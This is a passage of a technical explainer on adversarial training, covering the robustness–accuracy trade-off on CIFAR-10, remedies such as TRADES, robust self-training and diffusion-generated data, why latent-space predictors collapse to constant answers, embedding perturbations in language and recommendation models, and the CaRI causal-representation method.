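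A representation that matches the structure of the data can reduce the number of examples needed for robustness. In a second model, every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier can round each value to the nearer of the two and undo any change smaller than 1. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a fixed thresholding layer let networks reach a given robust accuracy on them with far fewer training images. Thresholding made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

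Robust accuracy also needs more data than clean accuracy on real images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. These results concern robust accuracy, so they don't yet explain why a shortage of data should make adversarial training worse on clean images.

### How a correct example can raise clean error

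Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) give an explanation with only three input values in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. In a version with convenient numbers, the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, so $x_2$ has no effect. The model is linear, and among all the weights that fit the training data exactly, training selects those with the smallest sum of squares.

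The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with label 1, and the fitted weights are $(0, 0, 1)$. We then add $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct label is also 1. It represents a perturbed example because the input changes and the label doesn't, although it isn't close to the original. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the sum of squared weights is smallest when they are equal, so the new weights are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$.

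On new data, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 10. The mean squared errors are

$$\text{one example: } \mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{two examples: } \mathbb{E}\big[(0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2)^2\big] = 0.25\,(1 + 10) = 2.75$$

The additional example was correct and the data contain no noise, yet the error nearly tripled. The example fixes the sum of two weights without fixing how to divide it, and the fitting rule puts half on an input that varies a lot and doesn't matter. In general, if the true weights are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with a positive sum, and the average squares are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the error rises exactly when

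$$s_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > s_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

Here the inequality is $10 > 3$. If both inputs had an average square of 1, the second example would have halved the error. A third example at $(1, 0, 0)$ would determine all three weights and eliminate the error. The harm comes from having too few examples for the fitting rule to find the right weights, and more varied data removes it.

Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they enlarged the training set, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had seen it grow. The two findings may come from different parts of one curve. Concurrent theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, predicts that under a weak attack the gap first widens with more data and then disappears. Under an attack strong enough to change the true label, the gap persists even with unlimited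 data, as in the Tsipras theorem.

### When robust accuracy falls too

With few training examples, adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy, which it is meant to raise. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) studied what they call directed attacks, which remove information about the object itself, for example by covering it, darkening it or adding motion blur.

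In Clarysse and colleagues' linear model, one coordinate carries the signal and the rest are noise. Suppose the signal is 6 for one class and $-6$ for the other, with 999 noise coordinates that have a standard deviation of 1, and 50 training examples. An attack that moves the signal by 4.5 towards zero can't change the true class. Adversarial training with this attack is equivalent to ordinary training on examples whose signal is 1.5 or $-1.5$. With 50 points in 999 noise dimensions, the points lie far apart, so the noise coordinates can separate the training classes by themselves. As the signal shrinks, the classifier that separates the training classes by the widest margin relies more on the noise, and the signal's weight relative to the noise falls to a quarter of its value under ordinary training. Their formula gives a robust accuracy of about 98% after ordinary training and 70% after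 adversarial training.

They proved that in this setting robust error always rises with the attack budget used in training, as long as there are fewer training examples than dimensions. They found the same pattern in photographs of land birds and water birds under an attack that changes the lighting. Adversarial training raised robust error when the training set was small and lowered it when the set was larger. The result doesn't transfer directly to the usual pixel attacks, which spread their budget over many directions and may barely affect the signal.

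### What TRADES controls

A model can misclassify an attacked image for two reasons. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly but so close to the decision boundary that the attack pushes it across. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built TRADES on this division:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

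Natural error is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to push them across. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, a TRADES network had 84.0% clean and 55.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its natural error was 16.0% and its boundary error was 28.6%. These add up to a robust error of 44.6%.

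For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a model $f$ whose sign gives the predicted class, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) \;+\; \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The function $\phi$ is a loss, such as the logistic loss, that is large when its argument is negative. The second term, which penalizes changing the answer under attack, doesn't use the label. A smaller $\lambda$ gives this term more weight.

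Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a line divided into intervals of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. The most accurate classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within reach of the next interval. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has natural and robust errors of 50% each. TRADES tends to the accurate classifier as $\lambda$ grows and to the constant one as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so too heavy a robustness penalty, meaning too small a $\lambda$, can itself cause a collapse to constant predictions.

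Researchers usually multiply the penalty by a weight, and a larger weight gives more robustness. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with two values of this weight. Raising it from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered clean accuracy from 91.49% to 81.92% and raised robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 from 3.31% to 41.50%.

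The perturbation budget used in training has a similar effect. Hou and Liu's plain adversarial training gave 84.07% clean accuracy and 31.29% robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255, and 88.51% and 26.78% with 4/255. Robust accuracy was measured under AutoAttack at 8/255 in both cases. In this range, gaining one point of clean accuracy means losing about one point of robust accuracy. A remedy that gains two points of one and loses two of the other therefore does no better than changing the budget.

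### Unlabelled and generated images

Raghunathan and colleagues tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary classifier first labels a large set of unlabelled images. Adversarial training then uses these images together with the original labelled ones, so the robust model is trained to match the ordinary model's predictions on typical inputs.

The three-weight example shows why this can help. Unlabelled inputs show that $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$. Of the weights that fit both labelled examples, $(10/11,\, 1/11,\, 1)$ give the predictions closest to the ordinary model's. Their error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.75 for the naive fit. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never gives a higher clean error than the ordinary model it starts from.

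In one experiment on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained model labelled 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which were then added to the adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% with plain adversarial training to 91.8%, and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. The same photographs raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the fair remaining gap is 4.6 points. The gain in clean accuracy depended on the ordinary model's labels. A method that used the photographs only to make predictions consistent under attack had 83.2% clean accuracy, lower than plain adversarial training.

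Generated images can replace unlabelled photographs. Most researchers now make them with diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to form an image. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) found that diffusion images raised both clean and robust accuracy, and helped considerably more than images from an older kind of generator. A ResNet-18 trained with diffusion images was more robust than a network with 16 times as many parameters trained without them.

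In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022), training on more generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 had 84.70% clean and 56.18% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with 50,000 generated images, and 86.30% and 59.74% with a million. A better generator also helps. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.58 points above the previous best. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on generated images, and slightly more when training also uses the diffusion model's internal features.

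Wang, Pang and colleagues used no external photographs, so the information their classifier gained was already in the original dataset. Adversarial training on that dataset alone had failed to extract it. The apparent shortage of data is therefore partly a weakness of the training procedure, which overfits a fixed set of images.

More training images won't remove all robust error. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws to networks trained on each generated image only once. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. An attack within the allowed budget can change the true label of those images, so no training method can be expected to classify them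 correctly.

### Changing how the network trains

A poor training procedure can destroy robustness while clean accuracy stays high. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a single-step gradient attack. Within a few epochs, robust accuracy against PGD can drop to almost zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises above clean accuracy. One such network, trained at 8/255, resisted single-step perturbations of 6/255 but failed at 2/255 because it had learned to handle little besides perturbations close to the training size. Varying the step size during training prevented this failure.

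Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, propose that adversarial training puts too much pressure on a network to keep its output constant. They measured how far an attack moved the network's class scores, the numbers it converts into probabilities. In an adversarially trained network, the scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. Wang and Liu infer that the network had learned the hard images too thoroughly and ignored useful information in the perturbation. A simpler reading is that these images started close to the decision boundary, so a small movement was enough to change the predicted class.

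The RPAT method trains the network to change its scores evenly between the clean and the attacked image. If a score falls from 5 to 1 under attack, it should be about 3 halfway between the two images. Adding RPAT to plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 slightly raised both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain in clean accuracy at nearly equal robustness was 1.51 points, from adding RPAT to ReBAT on a WideResNet-34-10. ReBAT is a strong method that averages the network's weights over training. The benefit depends on the starting method. With MART, which treats misclassified examples differently from the rest, RPAT lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 77.93% to 75.44%.

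In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues weakened the training perturbation on images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the budget changes their predicted label. This barely affected robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy, whereas weakening the perturbation on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses weaker perturbations for images near the boundary. It also attacks two augmented copies of each image, blends the results, and trains the model so that its prediction on the blend matches the blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies. The method raised clean accuracy by 0.77 points on a ResNet-18. On a WideResNet-28-10, it raised clean accuracy by only 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs, but raised robust accuracy by 0.80 points.

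Hou and Liu train one network on many budgets at once and give it the budget as an extra input. A small module uses the budget to rescale and shift the network's internal features. With the budget set to zero, their ResNet-18 has 93.85% clean accuracy, close to the 95.09% from ordinary training. But in that setting it correctly classifies only 11.68% of images under a PGD attack at 8/255, and a defender rarely knows which images an attacker has altered.

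With the setting fixed at 8/255, the new network has 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy under PGD, both higher than with plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, however, its robust accuracy is 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for plain training. Plain training with a smaller budget of 4/255 beats the new network on both clean and robust accuracy, so the apparent improvement is no better than the one from reducing the budget.

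Wang and colleagues observed that a few weights receive most of the gradient during adversarial training. In a ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, the top 5% received 67.7% of it. Their sparse fine-tuning method trains only these weights and leaves the rest as ordinary pretraining left them. Clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 82.55%, at about the same robustness. Freezing the other weights should have prevented this drop if adversarial training lost accuracy by disturbing weights that robustness doesn't need. Combined with TRADES, sparse training gained 0.76 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.34 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues say that the trade-off remains, and the clearer benefit of their method is lower memory use.

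### How much of the gap closes

All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each pair gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second, in per cent.

| Remedy | Network | Attack | Baseline | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 87.3 / 45.8 | 91.8 / 58.5 |
| RPAT | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 |
| RPAT added to ReBAT | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 85.25 / 54.78 | 86.76 / 54.97 |
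| Robust Alignment | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| Robust Alignment | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 87.49 / 50.96 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| Many budgets, set to 8/255 | ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 84.07 / 43.10 | 87.44 / 45.16 |
| Many budgets, set to 8/255 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 84.07 / 31.29 | 87.44 / 25.28 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | ViT-B | AutoAttack | 85.04 / 41.16 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
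| Sparse fine-tuning with TRADES | ViT-B | AutoAttack | 86.24 / 41.38 | 87.00 / 41.04 |

Each remedy is comparable only with its own baseline. A ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training reaches 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in Wang and Liu's experiments and 31.29% in Hou and Liu's. This difference is larger than the gain from any remedy in the table.

Without extra images, the improvements are small. An ordinary ResNet-18 has about 95% clean accuracy, and plain adversarial training lowers it by about 12 points. Robust Alignment recovers 0.8 of those points and adds 1.2 points of robust accuracy. If each point of robust accuracy could be exchanged for a point of clean accuracy, the total gain would be about two points, or a sixth of the gap. The same calculation gives RPAT about 1.5 points.

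Generated images help much more. Plain adversarial training lowers a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 94.78% to 87.49%. Adding generated images raises it to 92.44%, which recovers 68% of the loss, and robust accuracy is 16 points higher than with plain adversarial training. At equal robustness the recovered share would be larger, because training with smaller perturbations could trade some of the extra robustness for clean accuracy. At the higher level of robustness, the remaining loss is about 2.3 points. A fair comparison may put it nearer 3.5, because ordinary training would probably improve with the generated images too, as it did by 1.2 points with the unlabelled photographs.

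A causal method that gains one or two points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training therefore does no better than a smoothness penalty. To show that causal structure helps, it would need a larger gain on the same network, at equal robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If it also relies on a generative model, it should be compared with adversarial training on that model's images.

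## Why can a predictor on a learned representation collapse under adversarial training?

A predictor collapses to giving the same answer for every input when the attack on its latent codes is strong enough to make one class look like another. No predictor is more robust than a constant one under such an attack, so even perfect training leads to collapse. The encoder sets the distance between classes in the latent codes, and that distance may be smaller than the attack budget. In photographs, the distance is a property of the data and is probably large enough at the usual budgets. Training can also get stuck near a constant predictor when a better one exists, and that problem needs a different remedy.

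### What changes when the attack moves to the code

The encoder can learn to shrink a change to the image before it reaches the predictor. For instance, it might average neighbouring pixels, which cancels any perturbation that alternates from one pixel to the next.

A latent perturbation enters after the encoder, so the encoder cannot filter it out. The predictor has to withstand the full perturbation budget, and the encoder can help only by moving the codes of different classes further apart.

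### When a constant answer is the most robust one

Suppose the latent code is a single number $z$ and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, $z$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, and its mean is $+0.15$ in one class and $-0.15$ in the other. The best ordinary predictor classifies by the sign of $z$. Each mean is 1.5 standard deviations from zero, so clean accuracy is 93.3%.

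An attacker with budget $\beta$ moves every code by $\beta$ towards the other class. This has the same effect as moving the class means from $\pm 0.15$ to $\pm(0.15-\beta)$, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.15-\beta}{0.1}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $t$ standard deviations above its mean. At $\beta = 0.1$ robust accuracy is 69.1%. At $\beta = 0.2$ the two means have crossed over and it is 30.9%. A constant answer is right half the time with or without an attack, so at this budget it is the better robust predictor, and clean accuracy falls to 50%.

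In this example, the best robust cut-off stays at zero for any budget below 0.15, so clean accuracy stays at 93.3% while robust accuracy falls towards 50% as the budget grows. When the budget passes 0.15, clean accuracy drops straight to 50%.

A more complicated predictor would not help. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that for two round Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions, under an $\ell_2$ attack, no classifier is more robust than the best linear classifier with a boundary perpendicular to the line between the two means. Once the attack budget reaches the distance from each mean to the midpoint, useful robust classification is impossible.

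Training minimises a loss instead of counting errors, but for a linear predictor with the logistic loss the collapse comes at the same point. Let the score be $w \cdot z + b$. The worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by $\beta\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm dual to the attack's norm, so training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-y(w\cdot z + b) + \beta\|w\|_*\big)\Big)\Big]$$

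At $w = 0$ the predictor ignores the code. Give it a small weight vector $w$, and the loss changes in proportion to $2\beta\|w\|_* - w\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean codes of the two classes. If this is never negative, whatever the direction of $w$, no small step away from zero lowers the loss. The loss is convex, so no large step does either. That is the case exactly when

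$$\beta \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|$$

with the distance measured in the attack's own norm. In the example the right-hand side is 0.15. The condition holds for codes with any distribution and for classes of any relative size. It doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, which can survive a larger budget if the codes form tight, well-separated clusters whose class averages happen to be close.

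The attack budget needed to cause collapse depends heavily on the norm. If two mean codes with 64 coordinates differ by 0.3 in each, their Euclidean distance is 2.4, so an $\ell_2$ attack needs a budget of 1.2. An $\ell_\infty$ attack needs only 0.15, because it can shift every coordinate by the full budget.

### The slide towards the majority class

With unequal classes the collapse is gradual, because the best robust cut-off moves further to the side of the smaller class as the budget grows. Let $\pi$ be the share of examples in the positive class, $m$ the distance from each mean to the midpoint, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. In one dimension, Dobriban and colleagues' result puts the best robust cut-off at

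$$c = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(m-\beta)}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

As $\beta$ approaches $m$, the cut-off moves away without limit because the attack weakens the evidence from the code but leaves the class proportions unchanged, so the proportions increasingly determine the prediction. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the same pattern for classes with correlated noise, where the attack again changes the weights on the code but not the term for class proportions.

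The table keeps the means and standard deviation of the example but puts 80% of the examples in the positive class.

| Budget $\beta$ | Best robust cut-off | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy on the smaller class (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.046 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| 0.05 | −0.069 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 88.8 |
| 0.10 | −0.139 | 90.7 | 54.5 | 81.4 |
| 0.12 | −0.231 | 84.2 | 20.9 | 80.1 |
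| 0.14 | −0.693 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

At a budget of 0.10, the predictor misclassifies nearly half of the smaller class, although overall clean accuracy has fallen by only about four points. At 0.14, still below the limit of 0.15, it predicts the larger class for almost every input.

AUC would not reveal this slide, because moving a cut-off does not change how the examples are ranked. Here AUC is 0.98 in every row. It falls to 0.5 only when the predictor gives all examples the same score, as the logistic predictor does once its weights reach zero. An AUC of 0.5 therefore indicates a more complete collapse than always predicting the majority class does.

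A predictor can also collapse by never predicting one of the classes. Dobriban and colleagues describe three classes in a row on a line, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the examples. A classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust error than the best ordinary classifier, because the middle class has a boundary on each side and an attacker can push examples across either one. If the middle interval is narrower than twice the attack budget, the attacker can push every point in it across a boundary.

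### The scale of the codes

The collapse condition depends on the size of the budget relative to a distance that training can change. Enlarging every code tenfold makes a latent budget ten times weaker, so in the balanced example a budget of 0.2 would leave robust accuracy at 90.3% instead of 30.9%. An attack on the input would remain equally effective, because the encoder would also magnify its effect on the code tenfold. An encoder that is free to enlarge its codes can therefore lower the adversarial loss without becoming more robust to changes in the input.

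Many encoders cannot freely move the classes apart. If every code must have length 1, two class means are at most 2 apart, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 is always enough to make a linear predictor collapse. Variational encoders, which output a mean code plus random noise, have a softer limit, because their training loss penalizes codes that depart from a standard normal distribution. For a coordinate whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, a mean of $m$ adds $m^2/2$ to the penalty, so moving two classes from $\pm 0.15$ to $\pm 1.5$ raises it from about 0.01 to 1.1. Unless better prediction reduces the rest of the loss by at least as much, the classes stay close together. *Specify Robust Causal Representation from Mixed Observations* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty of this kind, and its experiments include the collapse on Yahoo! R3, a set of song ratings.

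A linear predictor collapses when $\beta$ reaches half the distance between the class means, so the ratio of $\beta$ to that half-distance measures how close the predictor is to collapse.

### Training that gets stuck

In the cases so far, the constant predictor is the optimal solution to the training problem, so a better optimiser would only find it sooner. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result for input attacks in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. For linear classifiers with $K$ classes and no intercept, zero weights are optimal above a certain attack budget. For example, if an attack can reduce an input to zero, every class gets a score of zero, so the worst-case loss is at least $\log K$ whatever the weights are, and zero weights achieve exactly that loss.

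The theorem doesn't apply to deep networks, but Liu and colleagues found that these can still end up as constant classifiers because they start out close to constant. With random weights, their CIFAR-10 networks had an average loss of 2.303 without an attack and 2.307 under an attack of 8/255. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of $\log 10$, which is also 2.303. During the first 2,000 weight updates of a ResNet-18, the gradients were large at small attack budgets and the network soon improved, but at large budgets the gradients were small and the weights stayed near their starting values.

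Narrow networks can also collapse because their units die. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every example is "dead", and adversarial training favours dead units because no perturbation affects them. If a whole layer dies, the layers after it receive a constant and the layers before it receive no gradient, so the network gives the same answer for every input and further training cannot repair it.

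Liu and colleagues showed that a better solution can exist in such cases. The narrowest of their small MNIST networks failed to train when the budget was 0.4 from the start, but reached competitive robust accuracy when it rose gradually from zero to 0.4. For a wider VGG network on CIFAR-10, a linear increase to 8/255 raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%. Robust accuracy under a strong version of PGD was almost the same, at 41.8% and 42.3%. With a ResNet-18, the gradual increase left clean accuracy unchanged and raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points. Nafez and colleagues' video detector probably benefited in the same way, since it kept far more of its clean AUC when the budget rose gradually.

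Optimisation can fail even for logistic regression, where the loss has no bad local minima. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that in ordinary training, a large constant step size lowers the loss after $T$ steps from order $1/T$ to order $1/T^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Under adversarial training, the same kind of step size can keep the loss above a fixed constant for the whole run.

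Computing the worst-case loss of another predictor, such as one trained with a gradually rising budget, can distinguish the two failures. If that loss is lower than the best constant answer's, the collapsed predictor is not optimal and the training procedure is at fault. For a linear predictor on frozen codes, comparing the budget with the distance between the class means is simpler. Once the budget exceeds half that distance, raising it gradually only postpones the collapse.

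### Embedding perturbations that improve clean performance

Perturbing internal vectors has also raised clean performance. Language models turn each word or piece of a word into a vector, called an embedding, before processing the sentence. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs these embeddings in several gradient steps while fine-tuning a pretrained model. It computes the gradient for the model's weights at each step, then updates the weights once with the average.

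On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. With an ensemble of seven models, the score of the larger RoBERTa model rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Single RoBERTa models on the development data give a clearer comparison, since Zhu and colleagues report medians over five runs. Accuracy on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 85.6% to 88.1%. The score on CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, rose from 67.6 to 71.1. The gain was only about 0.4 points on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples compared with CoLA's 8,500. The smaller gain on the larger dataset suggests that the perturbations mainly reduce overfitting, although the gain on MRPC, which has just 3,700 examples, was only 0.7 points.

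The worst-case attack may not be essential to these gains. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry that had to separate the logical form of an argument from its content. The team trained its model aggressively against content bias, and FreeLB stabilised the model. It scored 57.53 with FreeLB and the same with a loss that rewards consistent predictions and needs less compute. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model.

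Recommendation systems have shown larger gains. In matrix factorisation, every user and every item has an embedding, and the predicted preference is the inner product of the two. The usual training method, Bayesian personalized ranking, raises the scores of items that a user has chosen above those of items the user hasn't. He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, kept this loss and added a second copy of it, computed after a worst-case perturbation of the embeddings:

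$$L(\Theta) + \lambda\, L(\Theta + \Delta), \qquad \|\Delta\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of embeddings, $\Delta$ is the perturbation, which is limited separately for each embedding, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. The method started from embeddings that ordinary training had brought close to convergence. On three datasets, it improved the ranking measures by an average of 11.2% relative to ordinary training. On Gowalla, a dataset of people's check-ins at places, the share of users whose held-out place appeared among the top 100 recommendations rose from 50.7% to 57.6%. Further ordinary training brought little improvement. The best perturbation limit was about 0.5, and performance fell steeply above 1.

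The embeddings also grew during adversarial training, as expected from the scale problem. He and colleagues correctly point out that enlarging all embeddings equally would not improve the recommendations, because it leaves every user's ranking unchanged. The gain in clean performance must therefore come from something else. Their robustness figures are less reliable, because the same perturbation is relatively smaller when the embeddings are larger. A perturbation of size 0.5 lowered the ranking score on Gowalla by 26.3% after ordinary training and by only 2.9% after adversarial training.

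Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, offer a theory of why such training helps. In a simplified system with a single item, they proved that one adversarial epoch after ordinary pretraining gives a lower error than one more ordinary epoch, provided that

$$\epsilon < \frac{\min(\|u\|,\, \|\bar u\|)}{\eta\lambda}$$

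where $u$ is the user's embedding, $\bar u$ the average embedding vector, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The theorem compares the two methods after equal numbers of epochs and not at convergence. Part of the advantage is simply faster learning. With $\epsilon = 0$ the adversarial term is a second copy of the ordinary loss, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $1+\lambda$.

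The dependence on embedding size is more useful. In a test with five Gowalla users, recommendations improved as the budget grew, then became much worse once it passed a limit that differed between users. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave users with larger embeddings a larger budget. On clean Gowalla data, recall, the share of relevant items that appear in the top 20, was 11.35% with ordinary training, 13.06% with He and colleagues' method and 13.48% with personal budgets. On the MIND news dataset, the figures were 1.20%, 1.22% and 1.30%.

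### Why these models did not collapse

The clean loss in the recommendation objective gives some protection against collapse. In the linear model above, adding the clean loss to $\lambda$ times the adversarial loss changes the condition for collapse to

$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{1+\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|$$

With $\lambda = 1$, which He and colleagues used, the predictor can withstand twice the budget before it collapses. In the balanced example, it would still have 93.3% clean accuracy at $\beta = 0.2$, but only 30.9% robust accuracy. The clean loss keeps clean accuracy high but doesn't make the predictor robust at that budget.

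FreeLB has no separate clean loss, but it averages its loss over all the steps of the attack, including the early ones, where the perturbation is still weak. It also perturbs the embeddings before they enter the main network, so the many layers that follow can learn to use the other words in the sentence to counteract the perturbation. A small predictor at the end of an encoder has no other information to use.

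Both methods start from a trained model, so they avoid the early stage in which Liu and colleagues' networks got stuck. Both also use budgets small enough to leave the task solvable. He and colleagues chose theirs by performance on held-out data, which would rule out any budget that causes collapse. Someone who sets the budget in advance to match a presumed attacker could still choose one that causes collapse. None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Only one condition, the budget relative to the distance between codes, has an exact threshold, and that threshold applies only to linear predictors.

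### New predictors on robust encoders

An encoder that already resists input attacks can make latent training unnecessary. Suppose no allowed change to an image moves its code by more than 0.05. In the balanced example, an ordinary cut-off at zero then keeps its clean accuracy of 93.3% and has a robust accuracy of at least 84.1% against attacks on the image. Nern, Raj and colleagues (2023) proved bounds of this type in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, using how far an attack can move the codes to limit the damage to a linear predictor.

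Robust encoders can help on clean data too. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained linear classifiers for new tasks on frozen ImageNet encoders. The robust encoders were less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet but often gave higher clean accuracy on the new tasks. The classifiers learned from unperturbed codes, so no latent perturbation budget pushed them towards a constant answer.

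## Did a causal representation prevent the collapse in recommendation data?

Under adversarial training on song ratings, a plain model collapsed, but CaRI, a method for learning causal representations, did not. A version of CaRI without its causal term also avoided the collapse, so that term explains very little of the protection. The protection more likely comes from a penalty that trains the encoder directly on the labels and pushes the codes of the two classes apart.

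Yang and colleagues published CaRI in 2023. Its first version, called CaRR, appeared in *Generalizable Information Theoretic Causal Representation* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2022). The two papers describe the causal term differently but report the same results.

### Causes, effects and the bottleneck

CaRI assumes that three groups of factors produce an input. The parents are the causes of the label, the descendants are its effects, and the non-descendants are other factors that correlate with it. In one experiment on annotated photographs of celebrities, the label is whether the person is smiling. Yang and colleagues assume that being young and being male are parents, an open mouth is a descendant, and glasses, baldness, a moustache and lipstick are non-descendants.

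The model sees only the input $X$, which mixes all three groups. It should learn a code $Z$ that holds just enough about the causes to make the parents and non-descendants useless as further evidence about the label $Y$. The first part of the objective is

$$\min \; I(Z;X) - \lambda\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term makes the code discard information about the input, and the second makes it keep what predicts the label.

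This is the information bottleneck, an older method. *Optimal Causal Representations and the Causal Information Bottleneck* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) describes it as purely statistical and says it ignores causal structure. An open mouth is good evidence of a smile, probably better than age or sex, so a representation that keeps whatever predicts the label will keep the open mouth. Yang and colleagues prove that the bottleneck finds the causes if invertible functions link the groups of factors, but they accept that in real applications it can hardly distinguish causes from spurious features.

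They also prove a bound on the number of examples needed to estimate $I(Z;Y)$, and this bound is lower when $Z$ contains only causes. The result concerns sampling error and doesn't guarantee robustness to worst-case perturbations.

### The intervention term

The second part of the objective is meant to separate causes from effects. Changing a cause changes the label, but changing an effect does not. Putting a thermometer in hot water, to use an example from the 2022 version, doesn't warm the air. CaRI imitates such a change by shifting the code to $\bar Z = Z + t$ and maximising

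$$I(Z;Y) - I(\bar Z;Y)$$

Training rewards the predictor for assigning the recorded label a high probability when given the original code and a low probability when given the shifted code.

This is a weak test of causation because the shift happens inside the model and the recorded label stays the same. A direct test would have the person close their mouth and check whether the smile goes away. If the code represented the open mouth and the predictor relied on it, shifting that part of the code would change the prediction just as shifting a cause would. The term therefore favours codes that the predictor depends on, whether they represent causes or effects.

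In the 2022 version, the shift is $+0.8$ when the label is 0 and $-0.8$ when it is 1. In the 2023 version, a small network computes the shift from the input, and a penalty keeps the square of the shift near 0.8. The result tables match to four decimal places, so both versions presumably report the same runs, but it is unclear which shift those runs used.

### The attack and the three models

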